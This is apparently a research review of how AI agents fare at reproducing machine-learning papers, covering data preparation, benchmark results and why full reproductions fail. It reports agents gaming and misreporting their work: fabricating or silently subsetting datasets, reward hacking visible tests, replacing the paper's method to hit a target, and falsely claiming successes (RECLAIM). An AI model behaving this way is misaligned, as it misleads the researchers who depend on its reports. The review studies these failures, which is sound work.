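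The closed-source tool is the best evidence that agents can succeed without memorised code, since it had no public code. But its paper may still have been in the training data, and the tool was the simplest of the three.

Whether contamination matters depends on why someone is using the agent. A researcher who needs a working baseline benefits from anything the model has memorized, as long as the result is correct. But memorization misleads someone measuring research ability, because it won't help the model with a method that nobody has published yet.

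Wu and colleagues released only 12 of the 93 PaperBenchX tasks to keep the other rubrics and reference solutions out of future training data, but the papers themselves are already public. A stricter test would use only papers that appeared after the model's training ended. The ICML challenge on Hugging Face came close by using 2026 papers, but it had no expert rubrics, which are slow to write. Each PaperBenchX task took about ten hours of doctoral-level work, and each PaperBench rubric took several weeks, so the papers are no longer new by the time a careful test is ready.

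## Why is preparing the data hard to automate?

Zhao and colleagues supplied the preprocessing code for 12 of their 13 AutoReproduce tasks because papers often document this step poorly and datasets have no standard format. The supplied code ranged from 21 to 412 lines and made up about a sixth of all the reference code. A current agent could easily write most of those lines if it knew what they had to do, but it often has to guess and gets no signal when it guesses wrong.

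### From raw files to a training batch

*Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), a study of how well language models prepare tables of data, calls data preparation the most demanding phase of the work. Preparing data involves a series of choices, and most wrong choices don't stop the program from running.

| Step | Example of a choice | Would a wrong choice stop the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Accept a licence or apply for restricted records | Yes, there is nothing to run on |
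| Version | Use the original release or a corrected one | Rarely |
| Cleaning | Drop rows with gaps or fill the gaps with a median | Rarely |
| Filtering | Leave out users with fewer than ten ratings | No |
| Labelling | Count a three-star review as positive or negative | No |
| Splitting | Divide the data at random or by date | No |
| Scaling | Standardize each sensor or keep the raw readings | No |
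| Tokenizing or cropping | Cut off a long document or break it into pieces | Only if the size is wrong |
| Formatting | Store an image's colours before or after its height and width | Usually |

### Wrong numbers that look right

Consider an illustrative sensor whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.5. A model's forecasts are typically off by 0.2, so its mean squared error is 0.04. Standardizing divides every reading by 0.5, which makes the same forecasts off by 0.4. The error becomes

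0.04 / 0.5² = 0.16

A correct model appears four times better than the original if only the paper standardized its data, and four times worse if only the agent did. AutoReproduce's measure would give a gap of 75% in both cases, although the forecasts are identical.

*IN-Flow* (2024), a forecasting paper, measures errors on the original readings, while some comparable papers standardize the readings first. To keep its tables readable, it also multiplies the squared errors by a factor that depends on the dataset. For two datasets that factor is one millionth, so an agent that missed the note about this scaling would be aiming for a number that was off by a factor of a million.

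With several sensors, nobody can convert the average error afterwards, because each sensor has its own standard deviation. The choice of units can even change which model wins, as in this invented example:

| | Squared error, sensor 1 (standard deviation 0.5) | Squared error, sensor 2 (standard deviation 0.1) | Average, raw | Average, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.0205 | 0.13 |
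| Model B | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.0170 | 0.26 |

Model B is better on the raw readings, but its standardized error is twice as large as Model A's.

Scaling can also leak information from the test data into training. This happens when the program computes the mean and standard deviation from the whole dataset before splitting it, as *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) describes, instead of from the training data alone. The same mistake is possible with the medians used to fill in missing values.

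Suppose a sensor's readings average 10 during training, which covers the first 80% of the record, and 15 during the test period, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. Safe scaling uses only the training data, so it subtracts 10 and divides by 2. Leaky scaling uses the whole record, so it subtracts 11 and divides by 2.83, because the jump between the periods adds to the overall spread. Zero on the leaky scale is closer to the test readings, so a model that pulls its forecasts toward zero benefits from data it shouldn't have seen. Leaky scaling also divides squared errors by 8 instead of 4, which halves the reported squared error even if the forecasts are no better.

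That jump is unusually large, and leaky scaling often does little harm. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured its effect across 2,047 datasets using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Fitting the scaler on all the data changed AUC by no more than 0.005, while choosing the best of several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset about telephone customers, also found that leaky scaling alone had a small effect. Creating artificial examples of rare cases before splitting the data was a more serious concern, because those examples can end up in both the training and the test data.

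Roth's reassuring result may not apply to forecasting. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so the change of units that halved the error above would not affect it. Most of the datasets also had no time order. On those with genuine timestamps, splitting at random instead of by date raised AUC by an average of 0.023.

Even legitimate preprocessing choices can decide which model wins. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, ran 11 forecasting models with 16 combinations of preprocessing steps on about 29,000 series. Without preprocessing, Informer had an average scaled error of 106.75, compared with 2.77 for PatchTST, a later Transformer forecaster that normalizes its data internally. Standardizing the data lowered Informer's error to 5.51. Also replacing each reading with its change from the previous one lowered it to 2.25,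 better than PatchTST achieved with any combination. The researchers didn't tune the models' other settings, so this doesn't show that Informer is the better model. But an agent that left out one of these steps could reverse a paper's conclusion without seeing an error message.

Some systems have changed the data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two systems that carry out research and write papers. The AI Scientist v2 often used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, even though its instructions included scripts for loading the full data. Agent Laboratory also used only part of a dataset in one run and didn't disclose this in its paper.

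### Tests that start with the data ready

Most tests of reproduction, like the AutoReproduce tasks, remove much of this difficulty. CORE-Bench provides the authors' data and code, so an agent usually has to run the preprocessing but not work out the steps. The agents that rebuilt biology tools for the UK AI Security Institute also had the training data.

Benchmarks supply the data for good reasons. A benchmark needs a known right answer, and other researchers have to be able to run it, which is hard with restricted or undocumented data. Supplying the data also lets a benchmark measure how well an agent implements a method, without mixing in other problems. But the scores are then weak evidence of how well an agent would do with a new paper and a folder of raw files.

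### How agents do on data pipelines

Other benchmarks test data work directly, though few involve reproducing a paper. *ELT-Bench* (2025) has 100 tasks in which an agent collects data from sources such as databases and files, loads it into a central store and turns it into tables ready for analysis. The best agent at the time built only 3.9% of the 203 target tables correctly.

Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, repeated the test with a newer model in the same scaffold, then corrected errors in the benchmark:

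| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with all data loaded | 37% | 96% | 96% |
| Target tables correct | 1% | 22.66% | 32.51% |

Changing the model alone nearly solved data loading. Transforming the data remained much harder, partly because a table fails if even one column is wrong. Zanoli and colleagues examined 660 wrong columns and blamed the benchmark for a third of them. In one case, the agent calculated a country's economic growth rate as a fraction, such as 0.0441, while the answer key used a percentage, 4.41, so all 178 values were off by a factor of exactly 100.

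Most of the agent's own mistakes were faulty query logic (221 columns) or incorrect table joins (157). A bad join can drop valid rows or create spurious ones, and the query still runs.

Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones do much better on related tasks. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu et al., 2026) tested seven models on five sets of tasks. On KramaBench, a set of 104 questions about large collections of irregular files, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82% and GPT-6 Astra 81%, compared with 77% for people and 56% for the best agent published earlier. The top scores on the other four sets were between 60% and 72%.

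GPT-5.5 scored only 22% on KramaBench, mainly because it answered most of the questions without opening any data. When agents looked at the data but gave a wrong value, the most common cause was selecting the wrong data, for example by using the wrong column or filter. This accounted for about 40% of the wrong values, while faulty computation accounted for 9%. The language models that assigned these causes agreed only moderately, but the gap is too large to be explained by their disagreement. In one case, Opus used a stored average for a region's research spending instead of calculating the figure from totals, even though it had already done the correct calculation as a check.

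*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) comes closer to reproduction, because its agents had to reuse datasets that neuroscientists had shared. The agents' errors included filtering out recordings without good reason and assuming, without checking, that a dataset followed a common convention.

An agent that scores well on data preparation may not be good at reproduction. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) has language models prepare training data, then measures how well other models perform after training on it, so it rewards making the data as useful as possible. But an agent reproducing a paper changes the experiment if it cleans the data better than the original authors did.

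### What a better agent can't infer

Better agents should be able to fix problems that leave evidence in the files or error messages, such as unfamiliar formats, broken loaders and arrays of the wrong shape. The rise from 37% to 96% in loading suggests that agents can already do much of this work. Simple software can also catch some silent errors. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a tool that detects when code transforms the training and test data together, and fixes it by moving the split before the transformation.

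Even skilled engineers can't reliably work out a data-preparation choice that nobody recorded. One ELT-Bench column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user". The column matched the answer key only if that meant users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th, even though some users had scores above 87,000. Zanoli and colleagues tried five sensible definitions, including the highest reputation and the most posts, and none matched. They then asked three data engineers to work out this column and 29 others with faulty answer keys. On average, two engineers agreed on only 58% of the columns.

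Research papers leave similar gaps. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) checked whether 23 papers contained the information needed to meet each requirement in their PaperBench rubrics. The information was sufficient for only 5.4% of requirements about obtaining datasets and completely absent for 25.5%. It was sufficient for 60.6% of requirements about analysing results. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in research descriptions, lists many details that can be missing, including rules for filtering, labelling, splitting and deduplicating data.

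These gaps matter more as agents improve. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) had agents reproduce social-science results from the papers' descriptions. With the strongest agents, a fairly small share of the mismatches came from the agent's mistakes, and a larger share came from missing data or incomplete papers. One paper, for example, didn't specify how political party was coded as a number. An agent can still get the right result then if it happens to make the same assumption as the authors.

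An agent could also try every plausible version of the dataset and keep the one that reproduces the published result. Four unstated yes-or-no choices give 16 versions, and ten give 1,024. Testing them all takes more compute, and it makes a match weaker evidence, because with enough versions one may match by chance. An agent that does this should at least report how many versions it tried and how much the result varied.

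It would also help if agents reported why they failed. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), which used US cancer records, separates failures where the records were unavailable or the paper was too vague from those where the agent had what it needed but didn't attempt the result. Only the second kind clearly shows a need for a better agent.

Private data is another obstacle because an agent can't reconstruct records it has no permission to see. Even when a researcher has permission, the rules may forbid sending the records to an outside company's model. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) therefore uses tasks based on health and social surveys to test models that researchers can run on their own secure computers. Such models help people who already have access to the data, but not outsiders who want to check their work.

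### What authors could release

Authors can help most by releasing the code that turns the raw data into the model's input. *Neurodata Without Boredom* recommends working code that loads, processes and analyses the data, and suggests adding expected statistics that an agent can check its work against. For the Traffic dataset, these could be the number of time points in each part of the split, the mean and standard deviation of each sensor, and one finished batch. An agent that did not scale the readings would then find the mistake before training.

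A few missing preprocessing steps can keep others from reproducing a paper's results. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a paper on detecting AI-generated images whose results other people couldn't match. After several rounds of discussion, they found that their preprocessing left out some of the original operations. Once they added these, the results agreed.

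A written description of the data is a weaker substitute for code. Sourati and colleagues gave their agents accurate summaries of what each dataset contained. Weaker models improved by 3 to 5 points, but the three strongest gained nothing on average, partly because they sometimes relied on the summary and stopped checking the data. In runs where this happened, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. A language model had written the summaries from the data, so they couldn't include choices that only the original authors knew about. A note from those authors about how they filtered the data would help more.

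Released files also have to match the experiment. *RECLAIM* (2026) found seven papers whose released configuration or model description listed a different setting than the paper did. Authors can reduce this risk by releasing the exact files that produced the published table. Those who can't share their data can often publish the preparation code and summary statistics, so anyone who later gets access can check that they built the same dataset.

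## Why is a whole repository harder than one experiment?

Even with the data ready, agents do much worse on a whole paper than on a single experiment. AutoReproduce did far better than PaperCoder on single experiments, but hardly any better on the full version of PaperBench. A whole paper needs more code, and the pieces have to work together.

### What the files have to agree on

The main comparison in the iTransformer paper means training 572 models, one for each combination of method, dataset and forecast length. Besides iTransformer itself, a repository that produces all these results needs:

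- the ten baselines, which may expect their input in different forms
- the altered versions of iTransformer for the ablations
- shared utilities, such as the data loader, the training loop and the function that computes the error
- configuration files with the settings for each model, dataset and forecast length
- launch scripts that start each run with the right settings

A mistake in one file can affect results elsewhere in the repository. If a launch script passes the learning rate under a name that the training code doesn't recognize, the run may use a default value instead. If an edit to the shared data loader accidentally turns off scaling, all 11 models still run, but every result on Traffic changes. Ablations are especially sensitive to such mistakes because an ablation is only informative if it differs from the full model in one respect.

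An agent that reproduces a single experiment avoids most of this because it can write the settings directly into the code and ignore the other datasets.

*PaperCompiler* draws up a specification before coding to prevent such mismatches. The specification sets out which file implements each requirement, what the files pass to one another, and which files depend on which. Earlier methods for working in large repositories mostly assumed that this structure already existed.

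### How small errors add up

Suppose a repository has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the chance that all ten parts are right is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

With partial credit this agent would score 90% on average, but only about a third of its repositories would be fully correct. To get the whole repository right 90% of the time, it would have to get each part right about 99% of the time.

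In practice, errors often share a cause. An agent that misunderstands the paper's scaling may repeat the mistake throughout the repository. If errors always occurred together like this, all ten parts would be right in 90% of repositories. If instead every repository had exactly one faulty part, each part could still be right 90% of the time, but no repository would be fully correct. The share of fully correct repositories could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

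The calculation also leaves out the connections between parts. If there are ten connections and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance of a fully correct repository falls from 35% to 21%.

Testing helps because the agent can fix the errors it finds. The next table starts with the same agent and assumes independent errors:

| Share of errors found and fixed | Each part right | All 10 parts right | All 50 parts right |
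|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Half | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% |

In a repository with 50 parts, finding half of the errors barely helps, while finding 95% of them makes success likely. But some errors, such as a wrong default in an ablation, are much harder to find than a crash because they produce believable numbers.

### Removing one function, then two

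In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) measured how an agent's success rate falls as more code is removed. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses the repositories of four papers that other people had already reproduced. They identified 85 functions, averaging 26 lines, that the experiments need to run, and removed one to five at a time. The agent gets the rest of the code, the paper without its numerical results, and the commands that run the experiments. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

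| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Two missing, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

The last column is the square of the first success rate. Performance kept falling as the number of missing functions grew, and with five missing, most models had what Kim and colleagues call "negligible" pass rates. We would also expect this if errors were independent, since a 36.5% success rate per function would give only 0.6% for all five (0.365^5).

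With two functions missing, the models did somewhat worse than they would have if success on each function were independent. But there were only 94 tasks at that level, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 9.6% is nine successes, compared with the 12 or 13 expected under independence. Harder tasks also require more results to match, with the average rising from about six when one function is missing to nearly 12 when five are.

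The mix of papers also changes as tasks include more functions. One paper supplies 33 of the 85 functions but 86% of the possible sets of five, because the number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of functions. Kim and colleagues chose their test sets at random, so most of the five-function tasks probably come from this one paper, and the results on those tasks partly reflect how hard its code is.

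Other results from the same benchmark show that a model's errors on repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-4o solved 35.3% of the one-function tasks in one attempt and 48.2% in at least one of five. If every attempt had an independent 35.3% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 89%. GPT-4o must therefore have failed some tasks almost every time, and retrying those tasks helps little.

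Running and repairing the code helped much more. GPT-4o passed only 8.3% of the tasks when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, compared with 35.3% when it could choose its own actions and debug. The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. They then got the code running in 29.1% of all runs, but the repaired code was correct in only 18.6% of all runs, so over a third of the repaired programs gave wrong results.

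Kim and colleagues presented AutoExperiment at the ICLR conference in 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and $1 of model use. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents. They fall steeply as the number of functions grows because the model must get every function right, and for the same reason they would rise steeply with a better model. A model that got each function right 95% of the time would get all five right 77% of the time.

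### Getting a whole experiment right

An agent can also fail on a single experiment because it has to get several stages right. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. The agent gets a research question, a general description of the method, and the paper's repository with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion without reading the paper.

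| Criterion | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Implementation | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Code runs | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Everything correct and the code runs | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Both models worked in OpenHands, a general coding scaffold. The design and implementation scores give partial credit, but the last row does not. Kon and colleagues ran execution checks on only some of the tasks, so the 0.5% in that row is two tasks out of 420 and the 0.4% is one out of 235. Complete success was rare, and there were too few successes to tell which model was better.

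The average score across all the agents fell as Kon and colleagues added requirements. It was 20.6% when an agent only had to avoid prohibited behaviour, such as using made-up data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run.

Many failures involved pieces that were missing or didn't fit together. Missing components made up 39.7% of the problems at the implementation stage. At the execution stage, 29.4% of the problems were errors in setting up the software and 23.8% were errors in scripts and files, such as a model name that the software library didn't recognize. Incomplete data preparation made up only 1.8% of the implementation problems, probably because the repositories already contained much of the code for it.

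EXP-Bench tests more than reproduction, because the agents had to design the experiments themselves. They also had at most 40 minutes per task, and those in OpenHands often gave a plausible answer without running anything. Like AutoExperiment, the benchmark appeared at ICLR 2026 with results from much older models. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in early 2025, so the 0.5% reflects how agents did then.

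### Errors that span files

*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how agents use the rest of a repository. In each of its 28 tasks, drawn from 23 papers on language processing, a model has to write the code missing from an otherwise complete repository. In one condition, a program gathered the related code from other files and gave it to the model. In the other, the model worked as an agent in OpenHands and had to find that code itself.

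| Model | Related code supplied | Agent searches the repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.9% | 35.7% |

These are the shares of tasks that passed all their tests. All three models did worse when they had to search for the code, even though an agent can also run its work and fix it. The gaps are only two to four tasks, so they are suggestive at best. All three models were released by April 2025.

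Yan and colleagues attribute 13.8% of the agents' errors to problems with finding and using information in other files, compared with 43.1% to misunderstanding the task and 27.6% to fragile code. Some agents rewrote a function that already existed elsewhere, or made up a placeholder for a constant that another file defined. But the tasks left most of each repository intact, and an agent that has to write all the files has many more chances to make mistakes like these.

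Yan and colleagues also found that agents succeeded less often in repositories whose folders branched into many subfolders. The length of the file the agents had to edit made no significant difference. These results fit the idea that finding the right code was harder than working in a long file, although 28 tasks are too few to confirm this.

### Rebuilding a program with the original at hand

Agents now build much larger software than the functions in these tests. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch. The median program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files, and the largest has 2.7 million lines. The agent gets the documentation and a working copy of the program. It can run the program as often as it likes but can't read the code. Hidden tests then check whether the new program behaves like the original. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode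 (2026), agents also rebuild entire programs and can compare them with a working original.

The working copy is an unusually good reference because an agent can try a strange input and see within seconds what the program does with it.

Even so, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Full success is very hard here too because small chances of failure compound, and the median program has 770 tests. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 46% of the time. According to Snorkel AI's interview with John Yang, one of the benchmark's developers, GPT-5.5 was the first model to solve a task, a small program called cmatrix.

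Later systems have got further by using many agents. *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had agents save their work in a shared repository where other agents could inspect it and build on it. On 50 of the ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.5 agents working this way reached an average score of 79.4%. A single agent that the researchers kept prompting to continue reached 65.1% with a comparable amount of computation. The single agent gained little from more time, scoring between 63.1% and 65.1% at every measurement, while the group improved from 73.1% to 79.4% as work sessions increased from 100 to 500.

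Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested what the extra agents should do. In their teams, a lead agent gives tasks to workers and combines the results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Teams were most efficient when the workers explored the original program and made plans, while the lead wrote and tested the code. This worked as well as using workers at every stage and cost half as much.

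Using more than four workers to write code brought no further benefit. Samway and colleagues explain that more writers split the program into more files, which the lead then has to fit together. Agents working alone seem to avoid this problem by writing fewer files. The more successful solutions in the original ProgramBench test had a median of three files, compared with 15 in the human-written versions of the same programs.

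### The amount of code or the lack of a reference?

Agents might struggle with whole papers because there is so much code to write, in which case they need to get better at managing large projects. Another possible explanation is that they have nothing to check most of the code against. That would give even a very good programmer trouble, and authors could help by releasing more material to check against.

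Samway and colleagues provide some evidence that the reference matters more. They also tested agents on Commit0-Lite, 16 Python libraries that agents rebuild with the file layout and tests supplied. Scores are close to the maximum, although whole libraries are much larger than the single functions that the models failed on in AutoExperiment. Samway and colleagues warn that the models have probably trained on these public libraries, so memory may explain part of the success. CORE-Bench provides similar evidence, since agents that repaired the original code did better than those that abandoned it and wrote their own.

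Larger programs seem harder to reproduce even when agents can query the original. Every agent on ProgramBench has this access, yet the models did much better on small utilities than on large systems such as the video processor FFmpeg and the PHP language. Large programs also tend to do more complicated things, so code size may not be the only reason.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the effect of size more directly. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. In each task, the agent can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests use the same features in combination. Agents do better on the visible tests, and the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, which works out to about 8 points for each doubling.

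The paper interprets the gap as reward hacking, meaning that agents write code to pass the tests without meeting the user's real goal. Some of the gap may instead come from agents that try to build each feature properly but fail to make the features work together. In either case, as a program grows, tests of its separate parts become a worse guide to whether the whole program works.

No test here varies the amount of code to write while keeping the reference material the same. AutoExperiment comes close, but removing more functions also leaves less code to consult. With one function missing, GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%), because it could often infer from the surrounding code what the function had to do. With four missing and no paper, it failed every task, but it had both more code to write and less surrounding code to work from.

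A repository's size probably causes the most trouble when the code is hard to check. Agents can manage a lot of code if they can quickly test the parts and how they work together, but a research paper allows very little of this. Its tables give an agent numbers to aim for, but checking one can require training a model for hours. If the result doesn't match, the agent still doesn't know whether the error is in the data loader, the model or a setting in the launch script.

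A program that prints the wrong text fails the same test every time, but tests of machine-learning ideas are less reliable when they are quicker. In one machine-learning project, Shah and colleagues' agents rejected a good idea after testing it on only 128 examples. A later analysis found that tests of that size ranked five of 12 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with one of 12 for tests with 512 examples.

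An agent can still make a repository easier to check by building it in stages. For example, it could first reproduce iTransformer's Traffic result and save the model's output for one fixed batch of data. After adding each baseline or ablation, it could run that batch again, which takes seconds and would reveal any accidental change to the shared code. The first result and each baseline would still need their own full training runs, but the agent could get the parts right one at a time.

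## Why do agents miss the published result with compute to spare?

Running out of computing time does not seem to be the main reason agents fail to reproduce papers, even though training a model can take days. *RECLAIM*, a benchmark from September 2026, gave four agents a computing budget for each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The agents failed on most of the papers, and the failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their budget.

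### One result per paper

RECLAIM uses one result from each paper as the target, chosen before any agent started. The aim was to find the experiment that needs the least compute but still supports the paper's central claim. One example is SharpZO, a method for taking a model that links images with text and adapting it to a new task. Ordinary training runs a model forwards to get a prediction and then backwards to work out how to change the model, while SharpZO needs only the forward runs. The target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, after training on 16 labelled examples of each class.

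When a paper gives no tolerance, a result within 5% of the published number counts as a match. For SharpZO, that range would be 75.4% to 83.4%. For 35 of the papers, the agent instead has to beat a stated baseline or reach a threshold.

The agent gets the paper, any supplement, links to any released materials, and the target. It doesn't get the settings that produce the target, so it has to work these out from the paper. It also has to install the software, fix errors and decide how to use a budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 graphics card. The SharpZO experiment should take about four minutes, so its eight-hour budget would cover more than 100 attempts.

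Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run. It traces every reported number to the command that produced it and scores the run from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a reproduction. An agent that copies its number from the paper gets zero. The auditor can recalculate a result from saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. Human graders also scored the runs without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against the human grades, the auditor's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82, close to the 0.83 of PaperBench's judge.

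### Success rates and unspent budgets

| What the authors released | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 | Qwen3.6-27B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights (34 papers) | 41% | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| Code and data, no weights (33 papers) | 27% | 27% | 18% | 15% |
| No code (33 papers) | 12% | 15% | 6% | 6% |

The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. Every agent did worst on the papers without code. Only DeepSeek did better when it also had the weights, and that difference could be due to chance.

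Missing code may not explain the whole drop, because the papers without code also needed bigger experiments. RECLAIM estimates that these take 19 H100-hours on average, compared with 4 for papers with everything released. Scores fell as experiments got larger, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The unspent budgets are most striking for the 12 largest experiments, where the agents used about six of the 96 hours available (6.2%) per attempt and succeeded once in 48 attempts. These experiments were estimated to take 54 hours on average. The estimates are rough, since only 20 of the 100 came straight from the papers, but a ninefold gap means the agents seldom ran anything close to the full experiment. A bigger budget wouldn't have helped them, though an agent that made fewer mistakes would use much more of the time available.

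RECLAIM also avoids expensive experiments by design. At the $2 per hour that its developers assume, even the largest budget costs $192. In the SAI group's review, the median cost of fully reproducing one of ICML's top papers was about $8,900. RECLAIM shows that a lack of compute wasn't what stopped these agents on small experiments, but it may well be what stops them on whole papers.

### Stopping early

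One of MiniMax's attempts shows how an agent ends up with compute to spare. The agent was trying to reproduce SemCoT, which reports about 46% accuracy on arithmetic word problems. It got 39%, using the 200 problems in the authors' file instead of the 300 the paper describes. It estimated that another run with the full set would take 2.1 of its remaining 31 hours, but decided to report the 39%.

With 200 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 46% is

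√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The agent missed by 7 points, which is probably more than bad luck but could be chance. Another run would have helped to settle the question, and the agent could have afforded more than ten.

Agents also stop early on other tasks. RECLAIM cites MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild whole programs. In 97.4% of attempts, the agent stopped before using half of its token budget, usually because the visible tests had passed. Stopping at that point is easier to understand than stopping when the agent knows it has missed the published result.

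The scaffold may be partly responsible. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that agents building models for tabular data often left the models' settings untuned with plenty of budget remaining, and fixed the same bugs repeatedly. Changes to the scaffold, including a shared record of problems the agents had already solved, improved results considerably with the same language model. RECLAIM deliberately used a plain scaffold with no advice for particular models, so a better scaffold might raise its scores.

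An agent that uses more of its compute budget can still miss the published result if it wastes that compute. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how agents used simulated graphics cards that replayed the results of real runs. The cards were doing work the task needed 52% of the time, doing unnecessary work 22% of the time, and idle for the remaining 26%. The study used nine tasks on which waste had persisted, so these figures probably overstate the waste in ordinary research.

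### When time does run out

Some tests have limits tight enough to cause failures. *NatureBench* (2026) has 90 tasks from papers in Nature journals, mostly in biology, chemistry and physics. An agent gets the data and the problem but not the paper's method, and tries to match the published result within four hours, usually on one graphics card. *NatureBench* attributes 24.4% of the failures to insufficient time or budget, but 45.1% to the wrong choice of method.

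The developers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the papers and told it to reproduce the methods faithfully. It beat the published result or came within 5% of it on 30 of the 90 tasks. When it had to find its own method, it met the stricter standard of equalling or beating the published result on 33 tasks. Having the paper apparently didn't help, perhaps because many published methods don't fit into four hours on one GPU, and an agent free to choose its own method could pick one that needed less compute.

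A failure under such a limit is weak evidence of whether the agent could have reproduced the result with more time. The same was true of failures under the 12-hour limit in the UK AI Security Institute's study of biology tools.

### How the attempts failed

A language model read the record of each RECLAIM attempt and picked one main reason for the outcome. The table compares the two weaker agents, Qwen and MiniMax, with the two stronger ones, DeepSeek and Muse Spark.

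| Outcome | Weaker two | Stronger two | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 23 | 49 | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 23 | 53 | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model, data or split | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| Ended before producing a number | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| Couldn't get the software to work | 19 | 5 | 24 |
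| Never started the experiment | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the code | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| No label | 12 | 16 | 28 |

(One of the 73 successes has a different label because the agent measured a model other than the one specified.)

The stronger agents had far fewer problems with software and unfinished runs, and more than twice as many faithful runs whose results fell outside the tolerance. They were no better at measuring the right thing. A newer version of a model or a differently prepared dataset runs just as smoothly as the correct one, so an agent that is good at fixing crashes can still miss the mistake.

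Agents could have caught many of the 63 unchecked rewrites with little effort, because papers usually report results for simpler methods too. In one attempt, MiniMax was aiming for 65.9% accuracy. The paper's simplest baseline scored 61.4%, but the agent's copy of it scored only 54.2%. The agent should have realized from this gap that something was already wrong, but it kept building on the same code and ended at 40.8%.

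An agent may also find the problem and then ignore it. Qwen had to reproduce a route-planning result with one option switched off. The paper reports a gap of 3.25% from the best possible route for that setting. The released program treated the word "False" as true, so the option stayed on. The agent explained this bug correctly, but in the next step it wrote that the option was off. It then reported its result of 2.86% as a success, although this matches the paper's figure with the option on.

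In other attempts, the agent replaced the method to reach the target. Muse Spark wrote an optimizer from a paper's formulas, but after two passes through the data the trained model's accuracy was 11.8%, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. The agent switched to a standard optimizer, reached 89.3% against a target of 79.0%, and reported a reproduction. The auditor gave the attempt a score of zero. The agent's code for the paper's optimizer multiplied by the learning rate twice, which would make each step tiny at a typical rate such as 0.001. A larger rate might have fixed this, and the agent had used only 1.3 of its eight hours.

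### False reports of success

The agents claimed to have reproduced the result in 128 attempts, but the auditor confirmed only 73 successes, so at least 55 of the claims were false by its standard. MiniMax claimed 43 successes and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek, the most successful agent, claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. Subtracting the same share from every agent's claims would therefore correct them poorly.

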